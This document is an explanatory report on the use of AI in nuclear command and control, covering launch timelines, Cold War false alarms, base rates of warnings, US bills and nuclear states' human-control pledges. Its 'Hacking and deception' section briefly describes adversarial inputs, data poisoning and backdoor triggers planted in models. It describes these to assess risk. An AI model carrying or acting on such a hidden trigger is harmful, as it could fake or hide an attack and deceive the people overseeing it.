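# Should AI be used in decisions about nuclear and military escalation?

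## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The sensors, networks, procedures and people that do this make up its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. Governments, officers and researchers disagree about how much of this work artificial intelligence (AI) should do. Some want to keep AI out, others would let it advise while humans decide, and a few would automate part of a retaliatory strike. They also disagree about using AI in conventional war, because a state would usually come to consider nuclear weapons after a conflict had escalated, meaning that it had intensified or widened.

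The American system is the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it consists, by some estimates, of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and will cost about $154 billion to sustain and modernise from 2025 through 2034. It has to meet what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Speed helps meet the first demand, but the second calls for locks, codes and second opinions, which take time.

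### From a sensor to a launch order

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020), by a former missile launch officer, gives the most detailed public timeline. It describes minute by minute how the United States would respond to Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles |
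| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; the teams confirm the attack and predict its targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
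| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The satellites send their data to several command posts at once. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) lists the main ones as NORAD, the warning organisation that the United States shares with Canada; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces; and the command centre at the Pentagon. To count as a real threat, a signal needs confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But the radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect an ICBM only some ten minutes into its flight. By then, on Blair's timeline, the president has already heard the briefing. The two-sensor rule binds the warning teams but not the president, who, as Knight-Boyle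 points out, could order a launch before the ground radars had provided any data.

People assess the sensor data before a warning reaches the president. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes how analysts interpret the data and consider the international situation, because a lone warning is more likely to be an error when international tensions are low. A conference call then brings together information from different sources. It normally starts among duty officers, who add more senior people as the evidence gets stronger, and most calls never reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would bring in the president almost immediately, along with whichever advisers they could reach.

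Planners and lawyers prepare the options over years, long before a crisis. A military aide who accompanies the president everywhere carries a short version in a briefcase. A former aide compared the list to a breakfast menu. If none of the options fits, Strategic Command can draw up a new one. It can do this fairly quickly for a strike with a few weapons, but planning a strike with hundreds would take longer than a crisis allows.

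The decision is the president's alone. The president reads out a code to prove their identity, and the Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their safes, then unlock and launch the missiles, which nobody can recall. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates that this last step takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

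Blair estimates that a missile's half-hour flight would leave roughly six minutes for thinking, after a one-minute briefing. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, presumably because he allows more time to confirm that the attack is real. Missiles from submarines near the coast would halve the flight time, and cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might give no warning at all.

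These figures all describe one scenario, and Chambers and colleagues object to treating it as typical. They argue that a president can always wait. If an enemy had aimed at only a few US missiles, hundreds of others would remain, along with bombers and submarines, so there would be little reason to hurry. In a regional war, the president might have hours or days to revise the options as new information arrived. The objection is fair, but it doesn't change the worst case. Chambers and colleagues accept that a huge attack on US nuclear forces would leave only minutes, and that a president who doubted that the command system would survive might feel pressed to act before it failed.

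### Striking back early or late

The half-hour matters because leaders can choose between two ways of retaliating. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. It entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2019) collected. The alternative, called a second strike, is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Sources use the related term "launch under attack" differently. Lewis uses it for firing before the enemy's missiles land, while Hays uses it for firing after the first explosions.

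Successive US administrations have said that they do not rely on launch on warning, but they have kept the option. Its defenders, including Chambers and colleagues, argue that it makes an enemy less sure of destroying American missiles on the ground. Blair thought this benefit did not come close to justifying the risk of acting on a false or misread warning. He saw the command system as the problem, because submarines can hide for months but the network that would send their orders might collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. Strategic Command said at the time that the network was ready and reliable. Only a nuclear war could test that claim, and deterrence depends in any case on what leaders believe about it.

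Strategic stability depends on those beliefs. This report uses the term in its narrow sense, to mean a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. States come closest to it when each trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because it then loses little by waiting. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition, that no state has an incentive to enlarge its nuclear force. Other authors use the term more broadly, to mean the absence of any war between nuclear-armed states. A new weapon could damage stability in one of these senses but not in another, so claims that AI is "destabilising" need to be checked for which sense they use.

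Other nuclear states reveal less about their arrangements, which also differ from the American ones. Su and colleagues report that in China NC3 refers mainly to software and technical command systems, whereas the American term covers the whole infrastructure. British submarine captains carry "letters of last resort", the prime minister's written instructions in case all communications fail; there is no public evidence of an American equivalent. The Soviet Union acquired satellites good enough for launch on warning in the early 1980s, about a decade after the United States. It also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on the order to retaliate. Missiles fired within a region can arrive in minutes, so India and Pakistan, as neighbours, would have less time to decide than the United States, whatever their procedures.

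### Five jobs for a machine

The American sequence suggests five places where AI could do some of the work.

Software could search sensor data for launches and distinguish a missile's heat from reflected sunlight or space debris.

**Assessing.** Officers confer to decide whether an attack is real, how large it is, what it is aimed at and, hardest of all, what the enemy intends. AI could combine radar and satellite data with intelligence reports faster than they can. Hays argues that, if the software worked as intended, clearer warning data would leave people more time to confer.

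**Proposing options.** AI could help planners adapt a strike to unforeseen circumstances, estimate its effects or present the choices more clearly. Decision support is software that analyses information or proposes options, which a human may accept or reject. It can also be used at the assessment stage. In 2019, the US Air Force was leading work on a display tool of this kind for the president.

**Deciding** means choosing whether to use nuclear weapons, which ones to use, and against what targets. In the United States, only the president has this authority.

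**Carrying out orders.** Machines already do much of the encoding and transmitting of orders. AI might also check for forged or corrupted messages, or track which forces had survived an attack. The most extreme form of automation here is uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo, whose readiness is disputed.

The fourth job gets most of the public attention. But a president with six minutes to decide cannot independently check whether missiles are coming or draw up a war plan, and so depends on the people or machines that did the first three jobs. A rule that only humans may decide does not change that dependence.

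### Which kinds of AI, and which are in use

"AI" covers several technologies, and people often conflate them when arguing about nuclear weapons. Rule-based automation follows if/then instructions written by engineers. It can be complicated and it can fail, but a specialist can in principle trace a result to the rule that produced it. In machine learning, developers supply examples and the program derives patterns from them. A machine-learning warning system would need many examples of nuclear attacks. Since no such record exists, developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out. Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They can summarise intelligence, answer questions and draft plans, so they are better candidates for assessing and proposing options than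 for interpreting radar data.

Rule-based automation has been part of NC3 from the start, and nobody proposes replacing it with manual work. In the 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE used large computers to track bombers from radar data. Early-warning radars built after SAGE filtered cluttered signals automatically, and by the 1970s satellites were automatically recognising missile plumes.

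The role of machine learning is less clear. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with testimony six months earlier from General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of adopting them into the architecture of nuclear systems. In January 2026, Hays described the use of AI to combine warning data as under exploration. These accounts show that the United States intends to use machine learning to support nuclear decisions. They do not show that a working system exists in the chain from sensor to order, though secrecy may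 hide one. There is even less evidence about language models. By 2025 US federal agencies were trying them out for other work, and Shanahan worried that their output would enter nuclear planning unlabelled.

Officials usually respond to concerns about AI in nuclear decisions by promising to keep a human *in* the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans *out of* the loop, it acts and no one can stop it. For example, a missile-defence battery has a human in the loop if it waits for its operator's permission to fire, and a human on the loop if it fires unless the operator presses a button to stop it. Su and colleagues found that states have not agreed on what these terms mean or which actions they should apply to.

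In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ...". The word "informing" could extend the promise to detection and assessment, depending on what counts as critical. Even a strict reading doesn't settle how much the human must know or how much time they must have. The president on Blair's timeline counts as a human in the loop, and so does a launch officer who has rehearsed hundreds of times and turns the key within a minute or two of receiving the order.

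### How a conventional war can turn nuclear

AI outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) can still affect a nuclear decision, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. The most secure American communications satellites would carry a launch order, but Hays notes that they mainly serve conventional forces. Some missile-warning radars are also used for missile defence.

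Suppose an enemy in a conventional war disables such satellites to slow down American ships and aircraft. To Washington, the damage looks much like the start of a nuclear first strike, which would also begin with attacks on the command system's sensors and communications. US defence officials have said that an attack on NC3 would be highly escalatory. The president now has fewer sensors to check a warning with, and less confidence that a later order would get through. Both are reasons to act early and to put more forces on alert in the meantime. The enemy detects the alert and has to guess its purpose.

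A war between nuclear powers also weakens one of the safeguards against false alarms. Analysts discount a warning that doesn't fit the international situation, but during such a war a warning of attack is plausible. Blair observed that leaders who expect an attack are inclined to believe the alarm.

AI could add to the pressure by making conventional war faster. Armed forces want it partly so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how leaders who fear losing a war before they can make a reasoned decision may turn to launch on warning, or to pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the leadership. The United States has used pre-delegation before. By Blair's account, every president from Eisenhower to Reagan left such authority in place,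 and the Clinton administration withdrew it in about 1993.

Shanahan is more worried about information. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to find objects in surveillance images, and staffs may use language models to analyse a mission. Neither is a nuclear system, but a mistaken identification in one program can pass into another, then into an intelligence assessment, and finally into the president's briefing. By then, nobody present may know that AI was involved. This argument is based on how the systems connect. Shanahan cites no case in which this has happened, and says that no existing simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a crisis. The risk may be reduced because armed forces test their equipment and leaders have strong reasons to keep control over nuclear use. The strategic-stability article concludes that it is too early for evidence to settle the matter.

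### The race for more capable AI

States might use AI as a tool within their existing arrangements, but they also compete to build it. Several companies and governments are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (US government documents since September 2026 use "Super Intelligence" more broadly, for AI of any kind.) A state that developed either well ahead of its rivals might gain military advantages they could not match, perhaps including the ability to find and destroy their nuclear forces.

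Fear of a rival's AI could be a motive for a pre-emptive or a preventive war. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike, as when it launches missiles because the other side is fuelling its own. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Bombing a data centre because of what its owners may be able to do in two years would be preventive. Writers on AI and nuclear strategy often use the words interchangeably, and most of the attacks they call pre-emptive in an AI race would be preventive. A state considering a preventive attack has months to think or negotiate, but it has to rely on an estimate of its rival's future power instead of evidence such as missiles on a launch pad.

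*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems, while states that doubt this ability are more likely to automate work for speed. If so, a rival's progress in AI could change what a government is willing to automate by weakening its confidence in its second strike, even if the automation itself had not improved. The problem therefore includes both what AI should be allowed to do between the sensor and the launch order and how the race to build it affects the fears of the people who would give that order.

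## The case for keeping AI out of escalation decisions

Critics propose two bans on AI, and few would go further and remove it from every step between the sensor and the launch order. The first ban would forbid AI to decide to use nuclear weapons. The second would also forbid it to assess whether an attack is real or propose how to respond. Several bills in the US Congress include the first ban. Most sympathisers with the second ask for AI advice to be restricted rather than forbidden.

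### What the proposals would forbid

The American defence act for 2025 already sets a general policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. It doesn't prohibit any particular system.

Some lawmakers want to go further. Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which would have denied federal money to autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons, or choose their targets, without "meaningful human control". That bill lapsed, but the Senate Armed Services Committee took up the idea in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves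 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text largely follows a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Senate defence bill was still a committee draft in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) listed provisions from it and from the version passed by the full House.

Two other bills from 2026 set different limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Read strictly, this covers carrying out a launch order but not deciding to give one, though a machine that launched on its own would also violate it. The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not its nuclear ban.

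Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, a provision the Senate committee left out. Gillibrand's office calls this an "absolute prohibition", but the text is less clear. One section allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations", so a planner could presumably still ask it to suggest targets. Another sets out how officials would approve AI for the nuclear uses the bill forbids.

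Critics outside Congress pay more attention to how AI is used before a decision is made. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because AI may distort the information and choices that reach the human. Kimball wants the major nuclear states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

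The Federation of American Scientists gathered 30 nuclear and AI specialists in February 2025, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), describes concern about AI in every role connected with nuclear decisions, from launch authority to decision support and real-time analysis. It recommends barring AI from the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. For other uses, it recommends that the government write guidelines first and check whether a simpler change would achieve the same benefit.

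| Proposal | Jobs it would close to AI | Jobs it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Launching, and choosing targets, without meaningful human control | Detecting, assessing, and advice under human control |
| Senate committee's draft | Deciding | The other four |
| Slotkin's bill | Carrying out a launch, and arguably deciding on one | Detecting, assessing, proposing options |
| Gillibrand's bill | Choosing targets and carrying out a launch | Detecting, assessing, making recommendations |
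| Kimball | Deciding | The others, with automatic blocks on escalation |
| Federation of American Scientists | Deciding | Detecting; assessing and proposing only under new guidelines |

None of these proposals would completely bar AI from assessment and advice. But the arguments behind them often support going that far, because an error in a warning or a list of options can do damage before anyone makes the decision.

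### Three false alarms

The best-known evidence for human involvement comes from three Cold War false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test got into the live warning system, and screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and established in about six minutes that the alarm was false.

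Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the totals changed without any pattern and differed between command posts, and the sensors showed no missiles. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

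The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the new warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radars could not yet confirm or refute the warning, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

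In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working, and the fault lay in the equipment that processed or passed on their data. Officers caught the error by checking the sensor data directly, which a well-designed program might also have done. In 1983 the sensor was wrong, and no second source was available in time. Petrov relied on his idea of what a first strike would look like, which was not in the satellite data.

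People can easily exaggerate how close these alarms came to war. No president had to consider a launch in 1979 or 1980, and Petrov had no authority to order one. His superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. Petrov later said the odds that it was real were about even, and his reasoning would have failed against an enemy who fired a few missiles first to destroy the Soviet leadership.

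### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any one day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000 (nobody knows the true figure), and the system catches 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days.

In a million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch nearly all of them. There would also be 999,900 quiet days, with about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the 1,100 alarms would be real, or 9%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

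(0.0001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The result changes a great deal with the rate of false alarms and with the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds.

| Chance of attack on a given day | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |

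The second row is an argument for better sensors and software, and AI may help with this. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to about 50%, so a president could take an alarm much more seriously. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile. AI could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a faulty instrument.

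But even after that improvement, a state that retaliated automatically would be wrong half the time, so someone still has to doubt the alarm and look for other evidence. The last two rows show that the political situation matters, because the same alarm from the same equipment is almost certainly false in a calm year and probably true in the middle of a war. To interpret the alarm, someone has to estimate how likely an attack was before it sounded, and the sensor cannot supply that estimate.

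A second sensor helps more than a modest improvement to the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first one's, a second alarm would raise the probability of a real attack from 9% to 99%. This is why the United States requires two kinds of sensor to confirm a threat. But the benefit depends on that independence. If one AI program interpreted the data from both sensors, a flaw in it could make both appear to confirm the same mistake.

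### Missing data

Machine learning depends on examples, and there are almost none of nuclear war. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that AI for war planning would need large amounts of data about capabilities, geography and threats. To keep the risk down, the data would have to record what is true, without relying on theory. The two atomic bombings of Japan in 1945 tell developers nothing about how a state that can strike back would respond. A language model can learn from doctrine, memoirs, war games and fiction, but these record what people believed or imagined would happen. (Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, which raise the same difficulty.)

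The argument is weaker against using AI to detect launches. Countries often test missiles and launch space rockets, so developers have real examples of the heat these give off. Agahi points out that a program could compare a suspected launch with those examples. The comparison would not show whether the launch was an attack, a test or an accident.

Missing data also makes a finished system hard to test. To be 95% confident that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than 0.01% of days, engineers would need to run it for about 30,000 quiet days without a false alarm. That is about 82 years, longer than infrared warning satellites have existed. They can shorten the test by replaying old sensor data or inventing new cases, but they can only include conditions that someone has recorded or thought of. The designers of the Soviet satellites had not prepared them for the sunlight and clouds that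 caused the false alarm in September 1983.

### Errors that are hard to trace

When a machine-learning system makes a mistake, even its developers often cannot explain why. This would weaken the kind of check that worked in 1979 and 1980. An officer who sees a list of radar tracks can telephone the radar station, but may not know which data to question if the screen shows only "attack, 97% likely", especially if the program has combined dozens of sources.

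Gillibrand's bill would give the responsible officials the information they need to understand an important output, but only "to the extent technically feasible". With current models, that may not be much. The workshop report also raises an accountability problem, since nuclear forces have traditionally been able to trace each decision to a responsible official.

Although human judgement is also partly opaque (Petrov spoke of a gut feeling), a commander can question an officer, and two officers with different experience are unlikely to share the same hidden flaw. Copies of the same model would share it, so an error that one person might make on one shift could appear at once in every command post using the model.

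### Hacking and deception

An enemy could also cause errors deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists describes several methods. Attackers can make changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but cause the program to misclassify it. They can corrupt the training data, which is called data poisoning. They can also plant a trigger during training, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular signal.

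An enemy might use such methods to hide an attack, and a third party could use them to fake one and start a war between two countries. Some workshop participants suggested isolating nuclear systems from outside networks. This would make later break-ins harder, but it wouldn't protect against a model corrupted before installation or false signals arriving through the sensors.

Older software can also be hacked, so the risk of hacking alone does not justify a ban on AI only. However, machine learning systems are harder to inspect. A specialist can look for an altered rule in a conventional program, but nobody can yet read a large neural network and be sure that it contains no hidden trigger.

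### Too little time to correct a mistake

The officers in 1979 had time to telephone the radar stations because the system did nothing irreversible in the meantime. If a machine had been able to respond within seconds, the same data would have led to a launch. Crews cannot recall a missile, so the delay between warning and response was a safeguard.

Supporters of AI reply that faster analysis would give people more time to think. Some of the workshop participants thought a longer decision period would help, while others worried that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. The outcome would depend on how commanders used the time they saved. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) adds that speed could weaken human oversight of the war plans, which officials prepare before a crisis.

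Agahi gives an example from conventional war. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the work. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. The use of AI in the campaign does not by itself show that AI chose the school, and a nuclear order would pass through more hands. If Agahi is right, however, the military did not use the time AI saved to check the intelligence properly.

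Leaders could also gain time without AI. Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove much of the pressure to decide before the enemy's missiles land. A president who intended to wait for the first explosions would gain little from a program that saved two minutes. This argument is persuasive only for a state that expects enough of its forces and communications to survive an attack.

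### If AI became more reliable

The arguments from data, opacity, hacking and speed concern weaknesses of AI, some of which better technology could reduce. Other critics would object to a machine's decision even if it were accurate. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", whatever the merits of AI. The workshop report similarly argues that machines cannot feel or understand what their recommendations would do to people and societies.

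The workshop participants thought that arguments about AI's fallibility would win more political support than ethical arguments. That may be true in the short term, but a law justified only by fallibility becomes harder to defend each time the technology improves. The ethical objection lasts longer, but it applies mainly to the decision to escalate and gives little reason to keep an accurate program from filtering radar data.

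### Objections to a ban

Early warning already uses automation, and the workshop participants generally considered the older, rule-based kind low-risk. Kimball reports in the July speech that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission. The command has many tasks, and the statement does not show which of them use machine learning. Hardly anyone wants to ban the older automation, but that doesn't mean newer kinds of AI should take over assessment as well. The workshop report warns that AI could spread into the core nuclear systems by default because ordinary computing increasingly depends on it, which is a reason to write rules before that happens.

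A second objection is that people make mistakes too. The 1979 alarm probably began with an error by someone running a test. Another officer in Petrov's place might have followed procedure and reported the warning as genuine. We also know about human judgement mainly from alarms that ended well, and three successes are too few to show that people are reliable. Some workshop participants hoped that AI would counteract human bias. The objection is a good reason to let software check people's work but a weaker reason to let it replace them, because the two are likely to fail in different ways and each may catch errors that the other misses. That benefit shrinks if people simply accept the software's output, a tendency called automation bias.

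The most difficult objection to the stricter ban is that nobody has a clear definition of AI advice. The bills from Slotkin and Gillibrand use a 2020 law's definition, under which AI includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards goals set by humans. That could cover the conventional programs that the United States has used for decades to predict where a missile will land. A narrower definition might miss an intelligence summary that a language model wrote for another purpose and that later reached the president. "Meaningful human control" is no easier to define, and the Federation of American Scientists asks experts to define it for Congress.

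As a more practical distinction, the workshop's presenters suggested that AI output is less concerning when people have time to use it and can check it themselves than when it supports a rapid decision that nobody can verify. A rule along these lines would let planners use AI in peacetime to test their assumptions or find errors in a war plan. During a live warning, the rule would exclude any AI assessment or recommendation that officers could not compare with the original sensor data in the minutes available. Officials would still have to decide what counts as an adequate check, but they could test a proposed check by feeding false warnings to real crews in exercises.

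## The case for AI advice with a human decision

American policy lets AI do much of the work that critics want to restrict, as long as a person makes the decision. Software may sort sensor data, test a warning against other evidence and draft possible responses, but only the president can order a launch. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found similar views in all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Each saw value in AI for early warning and decision support and wanted humans to keep control of nuclear use. For Russia and China, though, much of this evidence comes from analysts and scholars, who may not speak for their governments.

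### What supporters hope to gain

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes a 2024 speech by General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command. Cotton expected AI to inform commanders faster, but added that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, also wants to preserve human judgement. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll thinks the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI in sensing, planning and command will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Preserving human judgement and adopting AI first can conflict, because a state that fears coming second has a reason to install software before it has finished testing it.

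In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, imagines a war in which American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. An AI model of China's leaders, aims and forces estimates a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, and a 20% chance that it would do nothing. It puts the chance of a nuclear strike on the Guam base at 10%, and of one on Hawaii at 2%. Planners could also run several nuclear options through the model to see which was most likely to end the war. Peters would treat the forecast as one input among several and would never let AI choose the targets or the course of action.

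Some Chinese scholars have made a related argument about intelligence. In a 2018 Tsinghua University report described by Saalman, they reasoned that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other and can't guess each other's intentions. They also feared that better reconnaissance would help an enemy find China's mobile missiles.

Shanahan, the retired air force general, is a more cautious supporter. In a 2025 passage that Peters quotes, Shanahan acknowledged that experts see stabilising effects in some contexts, but thought the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI made nuclear decisions much faster or reduced people's role in launching. On this view, the value of AI advice depends largely on how it affects the time available to decide.

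### Would AI give leaders more time?

Supporters often claim that AI advice would give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* sets out the usual reasoning, which is that AI could process satellite, radar and other intelligence data quickly. Saltini notes that American and Soviet planners gave the same reason for automating early warning during the Cold War.

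Blair's timeline of a Russian attack gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Satellites detect the launch after one minute and the warning teams report after four, so even instant analysis would save no more than three minutes. Officers then take up to five minutes to reach the president and call in advisers. Software can do little to shorten that step, and it can't extend the range of the ground radars. Three more minutes would be a large improvement for a president who has about six to think, but they would come at the start, when satellites were the only source of evidence. The deadline would not move, because it depends on when the missiles land.

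AI might give leaders far more time by spotting preparations for an attack. Saltini describes proposals to use it to find signs of a coming launch in satellite images, or to forecast threats from troop movements and supply lines. Such a warning could come hours or days before an attack, but it would be harder to interpret than a missile in flight, since a state may ready its forces because it expects to be attacked. Leaders who believed the warning could use the time to talk to the other side or to attack first.

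Even when software saves time, people may not spend it thinking if the software also gives them more to read. In two tabletop exercises run by Saltini's project, experts from the five NPT nuclear states acted out a crisis. One lesson was that AI could produce more information than leaders could absorb. Many participants went back to traditional systems for both early warning and data analysis.

Cotton told the Senate that AI would "accelerate" human decisions, which also suggests a different purpose from giving the president longer to deliberate. For the president to gain that time, commanders would have to keep the old deadline and deliberately leave the saved minutes to the president.

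### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Report to the NPT review conference, 2026 |
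| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, 2022 |
| France | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint paper with the US and UK, 2022 |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Report to the NPT review conference, 2026 |
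| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Arms control white paper, 2025 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement in Geneva, 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Statement to the United Nations |

The promises differ mainly in whether they cover the advice that leaders receive. India's promise covers only decisions, so AI could supply all the evidence for a decision without breaking it. The joint paper by the United States, the United Kingdom and France also covers "informing" those decisions. Pakistan accepted the same wording by endorsing the Blueprint for Action, a declaration from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. China and India did not endorse it.

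China's position has become vaguer. Its president agreed with the American president in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its white paper a year later mentioned only "relevant" weapons. Saalman takes the change as a sign that Chinese policy could shift. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) point out in a commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS that the 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and did not limit AI in the rest of NC3, where both countries had been exploring its use.

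Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection may be a convenient way to avoid commitments, but American lawmakers have the same difficulty with the phrase. The seven states have no common definition of human control and are not holding talks on how to enforce it.

### American law and policy

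The American promise dates from the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review. The Trump administration did not publish its own review in 2025, and in February 2026 Saalman could not tell whether the promise still stood. The government renewed it that May in its report to the NPT conference.

The 2022 promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, but the 2026 version leaves out those words. The change could make the promise stricter, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough to satisfy it. Congress has not settled the matter, because the policy in its 2025 defence act covers only the execution of the president's decisions.

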